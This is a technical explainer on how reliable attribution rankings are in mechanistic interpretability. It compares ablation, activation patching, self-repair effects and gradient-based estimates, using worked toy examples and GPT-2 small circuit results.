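# How reliable are attribution rankings for choosing which model components to inspect?

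## Ranking components for inspection

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. A language model has too many parts to study one by one, so researchers give each part an attribution score for its importance to some behaviour. They then sort the parts by score into an attribution ranking and study the ones at the top. Any resulting explanation of the behaviour, or attempt to change it, concerns only those parts, so the ranking's reliability matters a good deal.

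Most language models are transformers, which turn each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies in a transformed mix of their vectors' contents. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. An edge is the connection that carries one component's output into a later component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total.

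Heads, neurons and edges are parts of the model, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a second network trained to find them. The SAE rewrites a vector of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, roughly x ≈ bias + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ, where dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active on input x. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. An SAE latent is one dictionary entry together with its activation. Many papers call the latent a feature, though more careful usage keeps that word for the concept, which the latent may or may not capture. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and their sum explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.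 A ranking of those latents cannot account for the remaining variance, which is up to 35%.

"Component" can mean any of these, and the choice affects the result. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits single attention heads into independent directions and finds that one head can contain several directions with different functions. A ranking of heads would give all the directions in a head one joint score.

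Researchers rank components because inspecting even one takes a lot of work. To find out what one head does, a researcher looks at where it attends, tests what it copies and traces which later heads use its output. There are too many latents to inspect them all. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) report in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that they typically use SAEs with 2 million latents at OpenAI. To check a single latent's causal effect, they push the model's activations along the latent's direction, sample new completions and have another model grade them. They run this check on a top-100 list.

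### From a behaviour to a shortlist

The procedure starts with a behaviour narrow enough to measure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses unfinished sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. For example, GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The next step is to choose an output metric, a single number that is high when the model shows the behaviour. The paper uses the logit difference, which in this example is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

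Each component then gets a score on each prompt. One common method is to replace the component's activation with its value on a matched sentence, here one with three unrelated names, and record how much the metric changes. Averaging over prompts gives one score per component. Sorting the components by score gives the ranking, and a cut-off (the top 10, or everything above a threshold) gives the shortlist.

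A ranking also depends on whether it sorts by absolute size or signed contribution. Wang and colleagues found that replacing some heads lowered the logit difference, while replacing two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), raised it considerably. Those two would rank near the top by absolute size but at the very bottom by signed contribution. Their final circuit, the set of parts that they hold responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads. To find it, they started with the heads that affect the output directly, then scored the heads that feed those, and worked backwards, rather than relying on a single ranking.

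Researchers also use this routine on newer models. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) screens the attention heads of five language models by ablation (replacing an activation with a baseline value) to find those that match domain names with IP addresses. It also compares causal with correlational rankings of single neurons.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the procedure in statistical terms. Let S(e, x, x′) be the score of component e on prompt x with counterfactual x′. Researchers want the expected value of S over every prompt and counterfactual that belongs to the behaviour, but they only have an average over a finite sample. They also often approximate S, because exact scoring of edges takes two runs of the model for every edge and every prompt. They therefore apply the cut-off to estimates. When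 two components with nearly equal scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, a small error in one score can determine whether anybody inspects that component.

### Reproducible, and pointing at what matters

"Reliable" can mean that repeating the analysis would give the same ranking, or that the top-ranked components really drive the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. Sorting heads by layer number would give the same ranking every time, but it wouldn't identify which heads matter. Conversely, if 50 components matter equally and a noisy method picks 10 of them at random each time, every shortlist is correct, but any two share only two components on average.

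Reproducibility is usually measured with the Jaccard index, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives the heads selected with three random seeds in one experimental condition, in lists of 8, 7 and 6. The first and second lists share 6 of 9 distinct heads (0.67), the first and third share 5 of 9 (0.56), and the second and third share 6 of 7 (0.86). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs a mean of at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap repetitions (reruns on prompts drawn with replacement from the original set) to be called stable. The mean for the three lists is 0.69, although they come from different random seeds rather than bootstrap repetitions.

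When both lists have the same length k, some papers, including *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), divide the number of shared entries by k instead. This gives a higher score when the lists partly overlap. Two lists of 10 that share 8 entries score 0.8 on this measure and 0.67 on the Jaccard index. Whether a score is high also depends on the size of the pool. Two random lists of 10 from GPT-2 small's 144 heads share 0.7 heads on average, whereas two random lists of 100 from 2 million latents almost never share any.

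Rank correlation uses the whole ranking, so it can badly mislead anyone who only cares about the top. Spearman's version, which *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) adopts, correlates the positions that components hold in two rankings. It is 1 for identical order and near 0 for unrelated order. If the heads ranked 10th and 11th of the 144 swap places, Spearman's coefficient stays above 0.9999, but the top-10 list loses a member and the Jaccard index between the old and new lists falls to 0.82. If the top 10 stay fixed and the other 134 are shuffled at random, as might well happen if their true scores are all close to zero, Spearman's coefficient drops to about 0.19 even though the shortlist hasn't changed.

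A more local measure is how often a given pair of components swaps order. *The Disagreement Problem* defines the complement, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Suppose two components have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The component with the lower true score then ranks higher in about 24% of repetitions.

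These numbers don't measure whether the list is right. The natural measure of that is the share of the shortlist that is truly relevant, so a list with 15 relevant entries out of 20 scores 75%. The share of all relevant components that the shortlist includes also matters, because a list can be free of errors and still miss most of the mechanism. Both measures require a standard of relevance that does not come from the ranking under test. In a toy model, the formula provides one. In a language model, researchers rely on further interventions or on circuits that somebody has identified by hand, which are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues tested whether their own circuit performs the task as well as the full model, contains every component involved, and contains no irrelevant ones. They report that it fails the hardest of these tests.

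### What can change between repetitions

"The same analysis again" is ambiguous until one says what stays fixed. Five things can vary:

- The prompts. A researcher can draw new ones, paraphrase the old ones or resample them.
- The baseline or counterfactual. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, and used averages instead. They took the averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the task's own sentences would have preserved some of the information that they wanted to remove, such as the fact that one name occurs twice.
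- The scoring method, which includes details like whether to combine prompts by mean or by median.
- The learned dictionary, if the components are SAE latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that 30% of the features were shared. Dictionary size matters as well: *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows latents in a larger dictionary that have no close counterpart in a smaller one.
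- The model's own training seed.

The counterfactual differs from the other items on this list because a ranking that changes with it may still be correct each time. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise and got different circuits at different noise strengths, but they point out that each strength amounts to a different experimental question. A ranking that depends on the counterfactual is still a fragile basis for the claim "these are the heads that do the task", which is usually made without specifying the counterfactual.

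The evidence on whether rankings hold across training seeds is mixed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small GPT-like models up to 50 times and searched each copy for the head whose attention pattern best matched a given head in the original. In an 8-layer model, the average match was close to 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, and middle layers generally did worst. This is only indirect evidence about rankings, because it compares attention patterns rather than importance scores. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that in the Pythia family of models, heads attending to the previous token emerge at about the same point in training under every seed, but in different places in the model. By contrast, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026)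 reports a consistent ablation ranking of all 16 heads across five training seeds in a small physics classifier. This is surprising because nothing in the architecture ties a role to a particular head number within a layer, so one would expect independently initialised runs to shuffle the numbers even if they learned identical mechanisms.

Someone examining one fixed model, such as one a company is about to release, can ignore the model's training seed, which matters only for claims about models of a certain kind. The prompts, counterfactual and scoring method can still affect the ranking. If the components are latents, so can the dictionary, because the model does not determine a unique one. Using a single published SAE makes the scores repeatable, but the choice of SAE is still just as arbitrary.

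### Three things that go by the name of correlation

Correlated components cause much of the trouble with rankings, and two components can be correlated in three different ways. They co-activate if they tend to be active on the same inputs. Their directions overlap if they write similar vectors into the residual stream, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). They are redundant if either one is enough to produce the behaviour.

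Direction overlap takes the least compute to measure because it needs only the SAE's weights. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) stresses that, because it uses only the weights, direction overlap doesn't show whether two latents fire on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) therefore measures it separately from co-activation.

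Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of direction and co-activation are independent, using examples small enough to check by hand. In the first, the activation is always a positive amount z along a single direction g. One latent fires when z is at most 2 and another when z exceeds 2, both writing along g, so their directions are identical but they are never active together. In the second, the activation is z·(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ perpendicular, and each direction has its own latent with activation z. These two latents are always active together, but their directions do not overlap. The paper also shows that two latents with almost parallel directions can push the output in opposite ways if the later computation ignores the part they share and responds only to the small difference.

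Redundancy is independent of co-activation as well. If the output is a + b and the two components always have equal activations, co-activation is perfect, yet each adds its own share and neither can replace the other. Now let the output be min(1, a + b), which stops rising at 1, and let each component switch on (from 0 to 1) for a random half of the prompts, independently of the other. The ordinary correlation between them is zero. On the quarter of prompts where both are on, either would be enough. (Suvorikova and colleagues use a version of co-activation that does not subtract the means, and it comes to 0.5 here, so published co-activation figures are not always comparable.)

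*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes arrangements of components as logic gates. Components in an OR gate are redundant, those in an AND gate are both needed for the behaviour, and those in an ADDER make contributions that sum. Philosophers of causation call the OR case overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination is rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks. Wang and colleagues found a related case in GPT-2 small, where backup heads normally do not move the name to the output but take over when the researchers disable the regular heads.

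### A running example

A three-component model is enough to compare the scoring methods:

y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c

The input to explain has a = b = c = 1, and a component counts as absent at its baseline value of 0. The output is 1.4 on this input and 0 at the baseline. Components a and b are redundant, since either alone brings the first term to its maximum. Component c contributes a smaller amount that no other component can supply. All three are relevant by construction, so a shortlist of two must omit a relevant component.

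The first term has a precedent in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses a small network with two inputs at 1 and a reference of 0 to show how a saturated output causes problems for attribution. In a language model, a and b could be two heads that both copy the correct name, and c could be a head that separately gives weaker support to the same answer. Unlike the backup heads in GPT-2 small, a and b are both active from the start. The formula doesn't specify how often a and b are active together on other prompts or whether they write in similar directions.

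## Ablation and patching scores

An ablation score compares an ordinary run of the model with a second run on the same prompt, in which the researcher overwrites one component's activation and lets all later parts of the model recompute. If the output metric is the logit difference, the score is its value in the ordinary run minus its value in the altered run, so components that support the behaviour score above zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead scores a component by how much the expected loss increases without it, measuring loss against the full model's own predictions rather than the correct answers. A component that pushes the model towards mistakes therefore also counts as important, because removing it changes the output.

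Neither version specifies what to write in the component's place, and the ranking depends on that choice.

### What to put in a component's place

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 on every prompt. It carries almost no information about any particular prompt, but setting it to zero could disrupt everything downstream and give the neuron a high score. The objection is weaker for SAE latents, which are normally zero.

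Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps the constant offset and removes only what varies within the set. But the average may be a value the component never takes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no activations occur.

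Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen prompt. In support of this method, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues, who argue that using zeros or means takes the model too far from activations that can actually occur. But resampling gives noisy scores. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues resampled whole layers using 15 alternative prompts, and the effect differed substantially from one replacement to the next, so a stable score needs a fairly large sample.

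Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, a value from another prompt might make the model act as if it had been given that prompt. They want to measure only the damage from deletion. Any replacement chosen independently of the prompt deletes all the information the component carried about it, so if one such replacement does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing.

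Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower expected loss, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the expected losses under constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

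They compared the methods on the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 17.7% of the resample score and 33.0% of the mean score. By their reasoning, most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. They also correlated each method's ranking of the components with a ranking based on matched prompts. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Agreement with matched prompts does not prove that a ranking is correct, since matched prompts leave in place whatever information the two prompts share. But with a correlation of 0.590, two methods could easily produce different shortlists from the same model, prompts and metric.

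The methods also differ in how far they move a component's value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of true and false statements and puts every replacement value on one scale. The component's value on the original statement is +1, its value on the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Suppose the original statement is true, and a neuron's activation is 3 on it and 1 on the false one. Setting the activation to zero puts the neuron at −2 on the scale, well past its value on the false statement. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, an activation of zero is the midpoint. Both neurons' activations differ by 2 between the statements, but zero ablation moves the first neuron three times as far and may score it higher for that reason alone.

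### Corrupting one component, or restoring one

Activation patching takes the replacement activations from a matched prompt, which makes the test more specific. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, and using an Italian translation instead finds those that handle the language. A component that responds the same way to the original and replacement prompts scores about zero, however much the model's output depends on it.

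Patching can go in two directions. Noising starts from the clean prompt and replaces one component's value with its value from the corrupted prompt, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its clean value, which tests whether that component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

The running example, y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, shows how much the patching direction matters. Suppose all three components are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

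| Component | Fall in output when removed from the clean run | Rise in output when restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| b | 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| c | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |

Removal ranks c first and scores a and b the same as components that do nothing. Restoration ranks a and b above c. Apart from the tie between a and b, each ranking would come out the same every time, so repeating the analysis would not reveal the problem. Removing a and b together reveals it, because the output falls from 1.4 to 0.4, giving the pair a score of 1 even though each member scores 0. Single-component scores therefore can't be added to get the importance of a group.

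If the first term were a × b, so that the behaviour needed both components, the pattern would be the opposite. Removing either one would lower the total by 1, and restoring either one alone would not raise it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves more generally that noising cannot recover all members of an OR gate, denoising cannot recover all members of an AND gate, and either method recovers components whose contributions add.

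Restoring clean activations (denoising) also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution.

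It can be hard to tell whether a published ranking used noising or restoration. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* reports that circuit-discovery methods mostly use noising. Méloux and colleagues write that studies with ACDC and two gradient-based methods commonly measure restoration. Yet the ACDC paper describes overwriting activations with corrupted ones, which is noising.

### Self-repair in language models

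Removing some components of a language model affects its output less than their contribution would suggest. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small when they ablated all of the name movers (the heads that copy the correct name to the output) at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affect the output and selected the eight most influential. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, and the other four in various other ways.

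One suspected cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by studying a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured a direct effect and a total effect for every layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the rest of the model held fixed. The total effect is how that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

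In most layers, ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect suggested, even though it also disrupts later layers. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle depths, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Uneven repair can change the ranking. A head that contributes 1.0 scores only 0.3 if repair makes up 70% of its loss, which puts it below a head that contributes 0.4 and has no repair. If repair lowered every component's score by 70%, the ranking would stay the same.

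Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair is uneven. They ablated individual heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text rather than a single task. They defined self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair when ablated. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes later components overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

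Some of this comes from simple arithmetic in the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains gets larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but advise treating this as a rough indication. How often the normalisation factor shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the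 factor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in 100% under zero ablation.

They are not very concerned about how this affects finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out even when their scores are reduced by a large proportion. They expect errors among components near the cut-off.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the name movers to heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two that lower the logit difference in the intact model. These heads suppress a token that the model is about to predict. Without the name movers they have less to suppress, so they lower the logit difference less. The same paper finds that backup heads work by a different mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the two mechanisms separately in the larger GPT-2 XL. After ablation of ten retrieval heads (heads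 that fetch information from the prompt), total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from increased contributions by the other heads and feed-forward layers, excluding the copy-suppressing ones. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of the name mover 9.9 grew as GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on the indirect-object task, so a ranking made before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

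Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that components switch on in response to damage. They studied four instruction-tuned models that judge statements true or false. In each model, they gradually reduced the signal in the one or two neurons that carry over half of the effect. The contribution E of a downstream component changed roughly linearly, E(λ) = own + γλ, where λ is the position on their scale. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which means that the component was already counteracting the main neurons and ablation only reduced that opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit followed the same pattern. The linear relationship holds only for λ between −1 and +1, and the researchers selected the 81 directions because they write truth-related words, so the proportions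 may not hold for other components.

The distinction matters less for rankings than for explanations. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 1 at λ = 0. Single ablation therefore gives it the same score as a dormant backup or an irrelevant component.

### Overdetermined causes and the cost of testing groups

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller argues that these failures follow from the counterfactual theory of causation behind ablation, which says that an event causes an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither throw caused it to break. Ablation applies the same test to components, so a search that ablates one component at a time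 will miss both members of a pair when either alone is enough to produce the effect.

In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced, as when Suzy's rock hits a target just before Billy's would have. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption. Researchers can find these heads by ablating the components they already know and searching again. In true overdetermination, where both causes act at once, researchers have no known component to start from.

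One reply is that effects in neural networks are continuous, so redundant components usually still have some measurable effect. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda note that if backup heads restore 70% of a head's effect, the remaining 30% is often large enough to notice. Mueller accepts that contributions often add rather than duplicate each other, and he wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But he argues that researchers turn continuous scores into yes-or-no decisions as soon as they apply a cut-off. He also rejects the idea that missing a few components is acceptable, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

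The seriousness of an omission also depends on the purpose. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* shows that a minimal circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs only one member of each OR gate, whereas a complete account needs every member. Someone can therefore do without b if they want to know one way the model produces an answer, but not if they want to stop the model from producing it.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing in both directions, and Mueller agrees. This only doubles the number of runs, and it finds all three components in the running example. But it can miss relevant components in other arrangements. For example, if y = min(1, ab + cd), with all four components at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, removing any one component from the clean run leaves the other product at 1, and restoring any one in the corrupted run leaves both products at 0. All four components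 therefore score zero in both directions, even though they are all relevant.

The general remedy is to ablate groups of components, but there are too many groups to test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of all sizes. A dictionary of 2 million latents has about 2 trillion pairs. Mueller considers an exhaustive search intractable even with fast gradient estimates of each effect. Shapley values average a component's effect over all these subsets, so they have to be estimated by sampling.

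Randomly sampling groups of heads can miss the groups that matter. To test whether their circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining logit differences. The gap between the two was small when they removed randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads. When they built the sets greedily, adding one head at a time to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

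Mueller suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise, but it can also go wrong. In the running example, a search for the most damaging group would remove c first, and then a and b would each look irrelevant until the other was removed. Greedy pruning, which discards components that seem unnecessary, would drop whichever of a and b it tested first and then have to keep the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this explains why ACDC finds different circuits from slightly different inputs. When a model has redundant pathways, small differences in the data can determine which one remains after pruning.

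Removing a known group once and then rescoring everything else takes fewer runs, because the number of runs rises in proportion to the number of candidates, not the number of combinations. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows after they remove a chosen set. In their version of the indirect-object test, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

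They then tried to pick out the eight backups from the 141 remaining heads. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance). Single ablation scored 0.60 and the conditional ranking 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the conditional ranking's score fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted. The test somewhat favours the conditional ranking, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by how the backups behaved after the same three heads were removed.

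Conditional ablation also needs a starting set, which a removal ranking cannot provide when two components each fully compensate for the other's removal. A restoration ranking can provide one in the running example, because it puts a and b at the top. Once a is removed, b's removal score rises from 0 to 1, while c's stays at 0.4.

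## Gradient estimates of ablation

Every ablation or patching score takes at least one extra run of the model. Attribution patching instead estimates these scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output metric changes as each activation changes. Neel Nanda proposed the method under this name in 2022, but *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers had already used similar formulas to prune networks.

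Let u be a component's activation on the clean prompt, u′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and M(u) the output metric as a function of that activation. The activation-patching score is M(u) − M(u′). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces M with its tangent at the clean activation:

M(u′) ≈ M(u) + (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂u

Rearranging gives the estimate:

score ≈ (u − u′) · ∂M/∂u

If an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the metric M rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, the estimated score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. For an attention head, whose activation is a vector, the product is a dot product. The estimate is exact if M is linear between the two activations. Replacing the corrupted activation u′ with zero or an average activation estimates the effect of zero or mean ablation.

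For each prompt pair, one forward pass on each prompt gives u and u′ for all components, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components. Activation patching needs a forward pass for each component. That is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component.

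Kramár and colleagues sort components by estimated effect, then run activation patching from the top of the list down. Overestimating a component's effect wastes one run, but they may never test a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero. They therefore focus on false negatives, which they define by comparison with single-component activation patching, so a component that activation patching itself misses because of redundancy doesn't count.

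They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, which can change the ranking. A component that raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 1 this way, but would score 0 if they averaged the signed effects first.

### Edges and SAE latents

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to connections. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the score of the edge from component i to a later component j as

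score ≈ (uᵢ − uᵢ′) · ∂M/∂hⱼ

where hⱼ is the input to component j. The formula works because the residual stream is a sum: replacing i's output for j alone changes hⱼ by uᵢ′ − uᵢ. The backward pass computes one gradient per receiving component, and each edge then needs only a dot product. By comparison, patching every edge in Gemma 2 2B would take over 79,000 forward passes per prompt pair, going by the edge count in Sun (2025), *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*.

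By the chain rule, the EAP scores of all the edges leaving a component add up to its attribution-patching score. If a component has two outgoing edges, with scores of 0.5 and −0.4, its score is 0.1. Both edges could be on a shortlist of edges while the component is left off a shortlist of components.

For an SAE latent, which adds fᵢ·dᵢ to the activation vector, the estimate is (fᵢ − fᵢ′) × (g · dᵢ), where g is the gradient with respect to that vector. One backward pass provides the gradient needed for every latent in the dictionary. A latent that is inactive on both prompts correctly scores zero. Kramár and colleagues point out that exact patching is more practical when so few latents are active, citing early SAEs with 10 to 20 active latents per token for a layer of 500 neurons.

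Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a simpler version for their 2-million-latent SAEs. They ignore the latent's own activation and project the model's activation vector x onto dᵢ:

score ≈ −(g · dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a chosen completion, and x̄ is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The minus sign makes the score positive for directions that make the completion more likely. They distinguish this score from a ranking by gradient alone, which favours directions that could produce the completion whether or not they are active.

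The projection can attribute one latent's activity to another latent with a similar direction. Suppose two latents have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, and only the first is active. The projection of the first latent's contribution to x onto the second direction is 0.9 times the size of that contribution, so the second latent can get a similar score even though its SAE activation is zero.

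### Where to take the gradient

In the running example, y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, each component goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 on the clean input. Since each changes by 1, its score equals its gradient.

| Component | Gradient at the clean point | Gradient at the baseline | Average gradient along the joint path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

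At the clean point a + b is 2, past the bend at 1, so a small change in either has no effect. At the baseline the sum is 0, and the slope is 1 for both a and b. The last column shows integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as all three components move together from 0 to 1. The sum a + b reaches 1 halfway, so the slope for a and b is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second.

Component c ranks first by the clean-point gradient but last in the other two columns, so the ranking depends on where the gradient is evaluated. Kramár et al. and Edin et al. take the gradient on the clean prompt, while the one-step formula in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) takes it on the corrupted prompt.

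The first two columns exactly match the removal and restoration scores from activation patching, so the zeros for a and b are accurate estimates of removal. In a different model, y = min(1, 2a), the gradient estimate is wrong. Reducing a from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at a = 1 is 0. The gradient is therefore 0 in both cases, while running the ablation distinguishes them by giving 0 for the redundant component and 1 for the saturated one.

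Integrated gradients matches neither the removal score nor the restoration score for a and b, because it moves every component at once. Moving only a, with b held at 1, would give an average gradient of 0, which is the exact removal score. But each component would then need its own path, which requires the extra computation that the gradient was meant to avoid.

The lead of a and b over c is also small enough to depend on the numerical method. Software computes the average gradient from a finite number of steps. With three steps, taking the gradient at the start of each third of the path gives a and b scores of 0.67 each, while taking it at the end gives them 0.33 each and ranks c first again.

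### The false negatives found in 2024

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found two common reasons why components with large patching effects got low estimates.

One source of error is attention saturation. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score, almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score falls from 8 on the clean prompt to −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 8 is only 0.0003, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.003, less than a hundredth of the true value. On a prompt about which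 country Barcelona is in, gradient estimates ranked many important components of Pythia-12B low, especially queries and keys.

To fix this, they compute the softmax exactly and approximate only the computation after it. For each patched query or key, they calculate the new attention weights and multiply the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example, the estimate would use the true drop of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

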